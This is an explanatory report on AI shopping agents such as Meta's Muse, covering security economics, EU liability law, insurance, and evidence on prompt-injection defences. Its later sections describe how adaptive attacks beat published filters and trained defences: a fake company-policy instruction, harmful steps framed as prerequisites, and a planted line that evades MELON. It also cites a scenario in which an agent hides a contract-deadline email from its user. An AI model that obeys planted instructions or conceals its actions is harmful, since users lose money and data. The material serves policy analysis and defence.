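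Even an agent that only reads can do harm. If it can read mail and open any web address, it can send a bank statement out, so it has more than the lowest level of authority. Reversible actions can also become irreversible. A shop might let the buyer cancel an order for an hour and then refuse. Removing someone from a gym's waiting list looks reversible until another person takes the place.

### Whether anyone can supply the proof

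The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that tests of agents' security are immature, with gaps that can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during a test. If nobody can prove that an agent is protected, requiring that proof first could mean never granting the agent authority.

One reply is that the lower levels can produce evidence for the higher ones. While an agent only drafts, its maker can count the serious mistakes that people find in the drafts. If the true rate of such mistakes is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent drafts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives

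$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty thousand drafts without a serious mistake would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of such mistakes is below about one in 10,000. No single shopper could collect that many drafts, but a firm with ten million users could probably do it in a day if enough of them agreed to have their drafts checked carefully. Testing for ordinary mistakes therefore need not long delay giving the agent authority.

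The calculation does not work for attacks. An attacker has little reason to target an agent that cannot make payments, so a clean record at the drafting stage may not last once the agent gets a payment card. The maker would need to give test agents real powers over dummy accounts and pay outsiders to attack them. Even then, the test would cover only the attacks those outsiders thought of, so the table also includes a cap on losses.

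### What holding back costs

The NCSC accepts that agents are likely to bring significant benefits, particularly for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks. An agent that only drafts an order still saves the buyer the search, but she must complete the purchase herself. This limit would be a greater loss to people who find websites hard to use, perhaps because of poor eyesight.

Small delays also add up. If ten million people each spent two extra minutes a week finishing what their agents had drafted, they would spend about 17 million hours a year on it. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $173 million. In the earlier example of layered defences, each successful attack cost $5,000. When one attack in 500 succeeded, losses were $100 million, so withholding authority would cost more than it saved. If one in 40 succeeded, losses would be $1.25 billion, and withholding authority would save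 far more than it cost.

The figures are invented, but they show that the case depends on an attack success rate that nobody knows for agents in everyday use. People who want to withhold authority think this uncertainty favours caution. They can also point out that everyone loses a couple of minutes a week to the delay, while each successful attack costs one person thousands of dollars.

Restrictions may also push people towards less guarded tools. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, accepts that Gartner's caution makes sense but calls a blanket ban futile because the technology is already everywhere in business. An employee who cannot use an AI browser at work might put the same documents into an agent on her own laptop, where her employer cannot monitor it. A shopper who finds Muse too restricted could install OpenClaw.

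A company can reduce this risk by offering an agent that reads and drafts, instead of banning agents. Banks and mail providers can also limit what agents do in a user's account. If a provider applied the same limits to every agent, the user would gain nothing by switching to a more permissive one. But this works only if agents identify themselves, and Amazon's block gives developers a reason not to let them. Companies that want agents to identify themselves will probably have to admit some of them.

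Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other firms' agents out. It offers its own AI shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, and Bishop describes the block as part of a fight over who will control the customer relationship. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The block probably costs Amazon little for now because, as TechCentral.ie notes, people mostly use agents to research products and then choose what to buy themselves.

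Amazon's security concerns could be valid even if it has a commercial motive. It says its own tool for buying from other sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which are two of the rules it wants Meta to follow. But concerns about credentials and order histories would not justify blocking an agent from public product pages, which it can read without logging in. Amazon could allow that and still withhold access to accounts and the checkout. It could also publish security conditions that apply equally to its own agents and everyone else's. In its reported statements, Amazon does not name any test Muse could pass to regain access.

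## The case for making those who cause the losses pay

Meta decides how well to protect Muse, and Amazon decides whether to let the agent shop on its site, but if the agent emails a bank statement to a stranger, the customer bears most of the loss. Economists would say the right level of protection is the point at which one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of loss. Beyond that, the money would do more good elsewhere. A firm that bears every loss has good reason to look for that point, but a firm that bears only some of the losses will spend too little to reach it.

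The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, applied this argument to computer security in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). An attack on a firm imposes costs on people outside it, which economists call external costs. A firm can therefore act rationally and still invest less in security than would be best for society.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

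Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. They multiply the probability of an attack by what a successful one would cost the firm, and call the result $L$. The vulnerability $v$ is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, so the expected loss is $vL$. Spending $z$ dollars lowers the probability of success from $v$ to $S(z,v)$. The net benefit is the loss avoided minus the money spent:

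$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z$$

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending always helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. They then examine two families of breach function:

$$S^{I} = \frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}} \qquad\qquad S^{II} = v^{\alpha z+1}$$

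Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, the best amount to spend is below $vL/e$, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. It is often much lower, and in the first family with $\beta = 1$ it never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples from the second family, where $L$ is $400,000, security spending is worthwhile only if $v$ lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection is so expensive that the firm does better to accept the losses. An agent that reads strangers' email might be that vulnerable, and a firm following the formula would then leave it unprotected. But the formula covers only how much to spend on protection. A firm also chooses what to sell, and if it had to pay for all the losses, it might remove the agent's access to email until protection became cheaper.

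### Exceptions to the 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit applied to every breach function that met their assumptions. Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not, by constructing cases where a firm should spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure rose to nearly 100 percent. His examples start from threats that a fixed sum would remove completely. Suppose that $19 million would eliminate an expected loss of $20 million, with every dollar removing an equal share of the risk. Each dollar then prevents about $1.05 of loss, so the firm should spend all $19 million.

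*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, with separate proofs that the 37 percent rule holds whenever the breach function is log-convex. A breach function is log-convex when each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Classifiers may well fit this condition, since the first ones catch the crude attacks and later ones are less effective against the rest. A design like CaMeL probably doesn't, because its developers must build the interpreter and write the policies before it protects anyone, and then it stops a whole class of attacks at once. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result depends on there being no such fixed costs, so a vendor can't justify a small security budget for its agent just by citing the 37 percent rule.

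### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent has 10 million users, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing $2,000 because of it. The expected result is 10,000 losses a year, totaling $20 million. If the breach function belongs to either of Gordon and Loeb's families, the company should spend at most about $7.4 million a year on further protection.

The best amount to spend depends on how well the spending works. Suppose the function belongs to the first family with $\beta = 1$, and spending $5 million would halve the losses. The best amount is then $5 million, which reduces losses to $10 million and the total cost of losses and protection from $20 million to $15 million.

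Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the losses and its users bear the rest. Its own expected loss is $2 million, so the 37 percent limit falls to about $740,000. But the company would spend nothing, because the first dollar of protection would prevent $4 of losses and save the company only 40 cents.

| Share of losses the company bears | Its best spending | Losses that remain | Spending plus losses |
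|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.0 million | $10.0 million | $15.0 million |
| 50% | $2.1 million | $14.1 million | $16.2 million |
| 25% or less | nothing | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |

Nothing in the company's accounts would look wrong, because it would have made the choice that cost it least. But its users would lose $9 million a year more than if it had spent the $5 million and still borne a tenth of the losses.

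Real companies bear some losses without a court order, because customers leave and newspapers report their failures. Nobody outside Meta knows what share of the losses from Muse the company bears, so outsiders can't tell which row it resembles. A company's share is probably smallest for losses to people who were never its customers, like the gym member on the waiting list.

### When one flaw reaches every user

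The example assumes that users suffer their losses independently. The total would then fall between $19 million and $21 million in almost every year, and the company could budget for it like any other expense. If instead a flaw in the software that all the agents share had a 0.1 percent chance per year of costing every user $2,000, the expected loss would still be $20 million a year. But in most years nobody would lose anything, and about once in a thousand years the users would lose $20 billion together.

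The formula gives the same answer in both cases because Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about averages, which they consider unrealistic for catastrophic losses. A firm that feared ruin would spend more. Gordon and Loeb also leave out cases where one investment protects many sets of information with correlated risks, which is roughly the position of a company running ten million agents on the same software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in clusters.

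A small company has a further reason to underspend, because it cannot lose more than its assets. Making it liable for all the harm it causes may therefore hardly change its behaviour. Meta could survive a $20 billion loss, since it spends more than that on data centres and equipment in a single quarter. A start-up with $100 million in assets could lose only that amount, however much harm it did. Its expected loss from the shared flaw would be $100,000 a year, and the 37 percent rule would limit its spending to about $37,000.

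### What the EU's new liability law covers

The European Union has gone furthest in making software companies pay. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date a day earlier. The Directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), liability is strict, so an injured person must show that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

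This seems to be what the economists want, but the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. The text published by the Council of the EU lists death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damaged property, does not count by itself, and neither does a breach of privacy. If the shoe buyer lived in Europe, the rules would probably apply to her like this:

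| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover it? | Other possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs that she cannot recover free of charge | Yes | Contract law |
| Deletes files that she uses partly for work | No | Contract law |
| Emails her bank statement to a stranger | Not by itself | Data-protection law |
| Buys three pairs of shoes, or the wrong pair | No | Returning the shoes |
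| Opens a store card in her name | Not by itself | Consumer-credit and contract law |

Most of the harms an agent could cause on the shoe errand therefore fall outside the Directive. The same limit applies to bad advice. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, an article on the German reform, points out that product liability does not cover a faulty career tip from a language model.

For the damage it covers, the Directive removes several of a vendor's likely excuses. A company cannot make a defective product safe by warning people about it, so a notice that the agent may make mistakes would not be enough. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse. The Directive's example is a person who operates a machine without concentrating, which is similar to a user who approves an agent's request by reflex. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for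 the harm this causes. Legal 500 adds that the company owes no less if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product, and "hacker" ought to include someone who plants an instruction on a web page.

A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, since Meta has acknowledged that its models are susceptible. Meta's better argument would be that susceptibility is not a defect. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the existence of a better product does not prove a defect. Meta could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that is immune to prompt injection, because no firm knows how to build one. The user could reply that Meta did know how to require approval before an agent deletes anything.

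### Proof, and products already on sale

An ordinary user could rarely prove what happened inside an agent, so the Directive also changes the rules of evidence. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

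In Germany, courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could help when one company sells the agent and another supplies the language model. However, a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence does not create a presumption against the seller.

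Muse is outside these rules for now, because Meta has released it only in the United States. Agents that were on sale in Europe before the Directive took effect remain under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. An update that let a chatbot spend money for the first time could well count as substantial if it created a new hazard and the company had not foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

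National governments also have to write the Directive into their own law by 9 December. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters, had not published a draft as of 4 December. In October, Britain's Law Commission proposed similar rules for software and AI, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

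The EU had planned a second law specifically on harm from AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, leaving most claims for lost money to each country's ordinary law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### Security duties and audits

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to design them securely and supply security updates, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. Since September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

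A victim receives nothing from such a fine. But the two laws may work together, because a court applying the Product Liability Directive must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. A user whose agent deleted her photographs might then need to show only that its maker had neglected a required security measure.

Some American states are turning to audits, as Illinois has with SB 315. An audit does not shift any of the loss to the company. Its value to an economist is the missing information it could supply. A court could use an auditor's findings to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and an insurer could use them to set premiums. How much audits would help with everyday losses depends on what the auditor examines. An audit of whether a model could help build a weapon, for example, would reveal little about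 how often an agent buys the wrong shoes.

A Mint editorial from September considers a much wider liability, under which the leading AI companies would bear some of the cost when their agents find a security flaw and attackers exploit it before defenders can fix it. Mint suggests that this would encourage the companies to offer their defensive tools widely, including to small organisations. The rule would need limits, because if a company became liable simply by finding a flaw, it could reduce its risk by not looking, and the flaw would remain for attackers to find.

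### Insurance

Insurance could turn a company's uncertain future loss into a yearly bill. If insurers charged less for an agent that asked before sending email, its maker could weigh the saving against the annoyance to its users. The company would have a reason to improve the agent before anyone sued.

So far, many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurers are cautious partly because one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from all its customers at once, whereas the thousands of houses an insurer covers seldom burn down on the same night.

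A few companies now sell insurance policies written for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover for agents to an audit against its own standard. This is close to what economists would recommend, if agents that pass the audit cause fewer losses. The firm will need several years of claims to find out whether they do.

AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, warns that the new liability rules could leave gaps in commercial customers' existing insurance. The largest vendors may not insure against these losses, since they can pay ordinary claims themselves. Their incentive to spend on security has to come from liability or from the loss of customers.

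### Who pays for the wrong shoes

The loss from a mistaken purchase is one of the easier ones to measure, but it is still unclear who should bear it. American law lets software form a binding contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it acts for. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit does not cover charges by somebody she authorised to use the card. If an agent bought the wrong size, a bank could argue that she authorised it to buy things when she connected her card, and that it had merely used that authority badly. Her case would be stronger if the agent had ignored a limit she set, or if a hostile web page had caused the purchase.

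A European buyer has an easier solution, because she can return most things she buys online within 14 days without giving a reason, though she may have to pay the postage. This moves some of the loss to the shop, another outsider, which must pay to handle the return. The agent's maker still pays nothing, even though it could have prevented the mistake.

A payment company can offer better terms by contract, as Stripe does with its free returns for purchases that Muse makes through Link. If Stripe could charge Meta more when Muse's purchases led to more returns, Meta would have a direct reason to reduce Muse's errors.

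### Losses that are hard to measure or trace

Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or the vulnerability of the information, and that estimating the loss is also difficult. The problem is worse for agents. If an agent buys the wrong pair of shoes, the loss has a clear price, but it is much harder to put a figure on the distress of a woman whose private letters an agent has sent to her employer. A company that counts only the losses that are easy to price will spend too little on security, even if it pays for all of them.

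A victim must also discover the loss and connect it to the agent. If a company is fully liable but only one victim in ten can trace the cause and make a claim, the company pays for a tenth of the losses. In the worked example, it would again spend nothing on protection. Courts could restore the incentive by making the company pay each successful claimant ten times the loss, but the Directive provides only for compensation.

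Small claims create the same problem, since few people would go to court over $119. The Directive lets others bring claims on behalf of injured people and keeps the EU's existing system of collective lawsuits. Disclosure orders and records of an agent's actions should also help. According to Legal 500, a victim has three years to claim after learning of the damage, with a general limit of ten years, so a loss discovered months later can still be compensated.

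At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Felix Methmann of the German consumer federation called for victims to have a right to disclosure of evidence before they sue. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little practical need for it. He expected companies to hand over evidence voluntarily if it would deter a hopeless claim, and advised victims to sue at once if a company did not.

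### Payment after the harm

Compensation cannot undo the harm when a stranger has seen someone's bank statement. Economists reply that the prospect of paying changes what a company does beforehand, and that this matters more than the payment itself. That is reasonable for a large company that expects to still exist when the claims arrive, but it fails for the start-up with $100 million in assets and for anyone who distributes an agent free of charge as a hobby. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

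A fund could at least compensate victims when the company responsible has gone bankrupt. The Directive allows countries to set one up, preferably without public money. Methmann suggested that if future incidents show a need for a fund, it could be modelled on the one that protects German package travellers when a tour operator fails. To improve incentives as well, the fund would have to charge companies more for riskier agents, because a flat contribution would make careful companies pay for careless ones.

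Liability can also be too strict. Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the same hearing that the draft law went further than the EU required and could make products more expensive. A company that pays for all the harm its agent does, but receives only part of the benefit, may drop features even when their value to users exceeds the losses they cause.

If the company refunded every loss in full, the shoe buyer would have less reason to read an approval prompt or set a spending limit. Leaving her with a small part of the loss, as card law does with its $50, would preserve some of that reason. But this works only for precautions she can take, such as setting a $120 limit on the card. Making her pay when a classifier fails would not improve the classifier, because she cannot repair it.

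## How well filters, training and user approval stop attacks

A classifier's failure rate depends largely on who is attacking it. That rate helps determine how much users lose, so it matters to every argument about how much protection agents need.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. To measure it for the shoe errand, a tester could copy the shop's page, including the hostile review, give an agent a mailbox of made-up messages, run the errand many times and count how often the attacker received the bank statement. The tester would have to decide whether to count an attack as successful if the agent sends the statement and then tells the buyer.

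The success rate depends just as much on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people made 271,588 attempts to mislead agents and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 percent of the time. But participants could try out an attack before asking for a verdict, and they asked for only 67,634 verdicts. The success rate per verdict was 12.8 percent.

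The choice of attacks has the largest effect on a defence's test results. Many developers use a fixed list of published attacks that worked against some earlier model. They have often built the defence using similar examples, so a good score may only show that it stops attacks it was built to stop. A real attacker will also reword an attack that fails, which a fixed list does not test.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences that stopped nearly all attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new ones. Passing a fixed test still has some value, since criminals also copy old attacks, but it shows little about how well a defence would stop an attacker who adapts.

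### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks designed to beat each one. In each round, the attacker proposes several texts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. One version of this method trained a language model to write better attacks, another had a model alter the most promising texts over many generations, and a third used mathematical information from inside the target model. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

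| Defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% succeeded |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction | 96–98% succeeded |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% succeeded |
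| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | All succeeded |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% succeeded against each |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
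| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76% succeeded, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, while the other ten defences deal with prompt injection. Results under fixed attacks had been very different. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of attempts, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent. The tests differed, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

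Some of the successful attacks looked like ordinary instructions. One that got past the Protect AI filter claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a temporary tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A reader could recognise this as an attack only by knowing that no such policy exists, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many genuine instructions from employers. The attack on Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request, presented the harmful actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request didn't help, because the agent took the harmful steps in order to fulfil it.

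An attacker who knows how MELON works can evade it. MELON runs the agent once as usual, then again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. The adaptive attack added a planted instruction telling any system asked for a summary to ignore the other planted instructions. The agent then followed those instructions only on the first run, so MELON missed the attack.

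These results weaken the argument that several imperfect protections add up to a strong one. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. An attack that looks like an ordinary office rule can fool two filters for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers. The experiments don't weaken the makers' case for adding a sandbox or a hidden password, because these work differently from filters.

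The attackers could use a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see how confident the filter was that a text was hostile. A criminal might lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken but did not measure how much it would cost. AutoDojo's simulated attacker, which had less information and only six rounds, achieved a 28 percent success rate against PIGuard on one model, compared with 71 percent in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The tests differed in other ways too, but limiting an attacker's information and number of rounds probably helps.

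Those limits are hard to maintain when the agent is sold to the public. An attacker can open a Muse account, point his own agent at his own web page and revise the page until the attack works. He can't see the classifiers' scores, but he can see whether his agent sent the statement. Meta might notice him practising and close the account, but by then he may already have a text that works on other people's agents.

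Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight defences they tested with success rates above 50 percent. USENIX Security, an academic conference, lists the paper by Nasr and colleagues for 2026. Five of the paper's 14 researchers also helped design CaMeL, which is not among the 12 defences, so they have some interest in showing that filters and training fall short. But they published examples of the attacks, and several work for companies that rely on such defences.

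The results show how badly the main alternative to fixed rules can fail. This strengthens the case for fixed rules but doesn't show that they work. The results also support withholding authority from agents, because a customer can't safely base a spending limit on a 2 percent attack success rate if an attacker can raise it to 96 percent by trying harder.

### Public competitions

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe gives a better idea of what many people can do against complete models. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email and shopping software, wrote programs, or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as a review or a code comment.

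To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. Ordinary software checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model judged whether its reply concealed them.

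Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so customers can't assume that a more capable agent will be safer.

The participants knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In other ways their task was harder than a real attacker's. They had only one turn in each attempt, and an attack that worked usually didn't count if it left a trace in the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

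Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model. This suggests that each model has more than a few weaknesses, because otherwise new successes should have become rarer as the contest went on, though the contest was short and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Some general attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. An attacker who finds a template that works on one company's shopping agent may be able to use it on a competitor's.

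A larger competition on the same platform in 2025 had a similar overall success rate. Zou and colleagues reported that more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents succeeded, or about 3.3 percent. The similarity to 3.2 percent is probably a coincidence, since the two contests had different models and rules, and the earlier one included attacks typed by the user.

Both contests give the makers some support, because most attempts failed even when people knew their targets and could win money. The 17-fold gap between the best and worst models in 2026 suggests that a company's choices affect the risk considerably. The gap also supports the case for liability, because a company that had to pay for successful attacks would have a reason to make its models more resistant. Gray Swan AI, which ran the contest, wrote the paper with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of the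 tested companies' own staff helped report the results.

### What the makers' own tests show

Meta has also published test results comparing its Muse Spark models with competitors' models. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), the first Muse Spark did much worse than most of its competitors. Its successor had largely caught up by July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The rates below are for one attempt at each attack, without the safeguards that a finished product adds around the model.

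| Model | AgentDojo | Gray Swan's attack collection |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Figures are comparable only within a column, because the attacks differ between columns. Meta ran or commissioned all the tests, including those of rival companies' models. The results are already a little old. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported a newer Meta model on 2 September, the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced models.

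The change between the two Muse Spark models is the best evidence here for the makers' position. In ten weeks, Meta reduced the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks by a factor of about 20. If the improvement carried over to real attacks, losses from them would fall by about 95 percent, and a company could reasonably prefer more training to a design that halves the number of tasks its agent completes.

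Meta's result on Gray Swan's collection of attacks might not carry over to new attacks. The result is more convincing than a test of Meta's own, because Gray Swan is a separate company and its collection is private, but the collection is still a fixed list. In April, Meta wrote that it was adding adaptive attacks to its training. Experience with image recognition suggests that this is the right approach. Nasr and colleagues note that training has produced meaningful protection there only when developers generated new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used.

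The three prompt-injection tests in the July report also don't include the one most relevant to a shopper. In April, Meta tested whether planted text could make web-searching agents give false answers, leak personal details or pass on dangerous links. In Meta's example, someone asks about an old drug and gets the right answer, followed by a link from the attacker to a site where they can supposedly "verify the sources". A single attempt succeeded against Muse Spark 1.0 in 22.2 percent of the simpler cases and 77.3 percent of the harder ones. The July report therefore doesn't show how much Muse Spark 1.1 improved on this test.

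Attacks on the same model therefore succeeded roughly 6, 12, 22 and 77 percent of the time in four tests that each allowed one attempt. The rates differ partly because web research gives an agent much more text to read, so an attacker has more places to hide an instruction. The harder web test also used attacks from a specialist company that could plant text in several places at once. That test had only 30 pairs of user task and attack, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the difference from the other tests is too large to be chance. Customers would learn almost nothing from a single published rate if the maker didn't describe the test.

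In Meta's jailbreak tests, the most determined attacks succeeded more often against the complete Meta AI assistant (52.0 percent) than against the Muse Spark model without safeguards (44.6 percent). Usually the model without safeguards should do worse. Meta traced most of the difference to the assistant's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to help. Before Meta revised those instructions, the rate for the assistant was 63 percent. Muse has its own instructions and safeguards, so customers need a test of the whole product, because the rate for the model alone doesn't show how often attacks on Muse would succeed.

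### One percent, a hundred times

An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, by the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$. To keep that chance below 1 percent, a maker would need to lower the success rate of each attempt to about one in 10,000. The lowest single-attempt rate in Meta's July results is one in 1,000.

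The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Gray Swan's tests for Meta in April show how far real attacks depart from this assumption. For each harmful action, Gray Swan drew up to 100 different attacks from its collection and recorded whether at least one worked.

| Model | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 100 attacks if independent |
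|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.7% | 31.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 9.4% | 32.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 21.7% | 18% |

For three of the models, the formula predicts far too many successes at 100 attacks. One likely reason is that some harmful actions are harder to cause than others. Suppose half the actions were impossible to cause and each attack on the other half worked 2 percent of the time. The average success rate would still be 1 percent for one attack, but it would be 9 percent over ten attacks and 43 percent over 100. Gemini's results look much like this, although other patterns could also produce them.

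Repeating the same text raises an attacker's success rate even less. In Meta's harder web test, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30.7 percent of cases with one attempt and 36.7 percent with five identical attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the five would have succeeded in 84 percent of cases. A model that ignores an instruction once will usually ignore it again. The spammer with 500 emails therefore needs 500 different attacks, which a language model could supply.

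Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and the formula doesn't allow for that. The danger is larger once he finds a text that works on one Muse agent. His chance against the next user is then higher than 1 percent, and he can send the text to everyone until Meta notices. It may still fail sometimes, since users have different mailboxes and the model's choices vary, but one success in testing can lead to thousands of successful attacks on users.

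The ranking of models can change with the number of attempts, as it did for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A single-attempt rate is the right measure for an attacker who gets only one chance. Meta argues that it is also right where safeguards interrupt an attacker before he can adapt, which is why the makers' case depends so much on good monitoring. Monitoring works best against an attacker who must use the company's own service for every attempt. An attacker who plants text on web pages can wait for agents to visit, and he may have no account for the company to close.

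The results for many attempts are more relevant than those for single attempts when deciding how much authority to grant an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 99.8 percent of single attacks, but for more than a fifth of the harmful actions, at least one of 100 attacks worked. That might be acceptable for an agent with a $120 card, but it would be hard to accept for one that can empty a savings account, because the stolen savings would pay for far more than 100 attempts.

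### The user as the last barrier

If an attack gets past both the filters and the model, the agent may still have to ask the user for approval before it acts. Most published figures on how people respond to these requests are from programmers.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of the requests it showed them. This rate doesn't measure how many attacks users stop. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9 percent. A user who refused 7 percent of requests at random would stop only 7 percent of the attacks. Someone who read every request, refused all the harmful ones and also refused many harmless ones because she preferred another approach could have the same 93 percent approval rate and stop every attack.

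To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to mix some harmful requests with the ordinary ones and count how many people approved the harmful ones. Until somebody does that for a product like Muse, we can only guess how strong this barrier is, but there are good reasons to guess low. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, as the main difficulties of designs that keep a person in charge. Both should get worse as the agent gets better, because a user who has seen 500 harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

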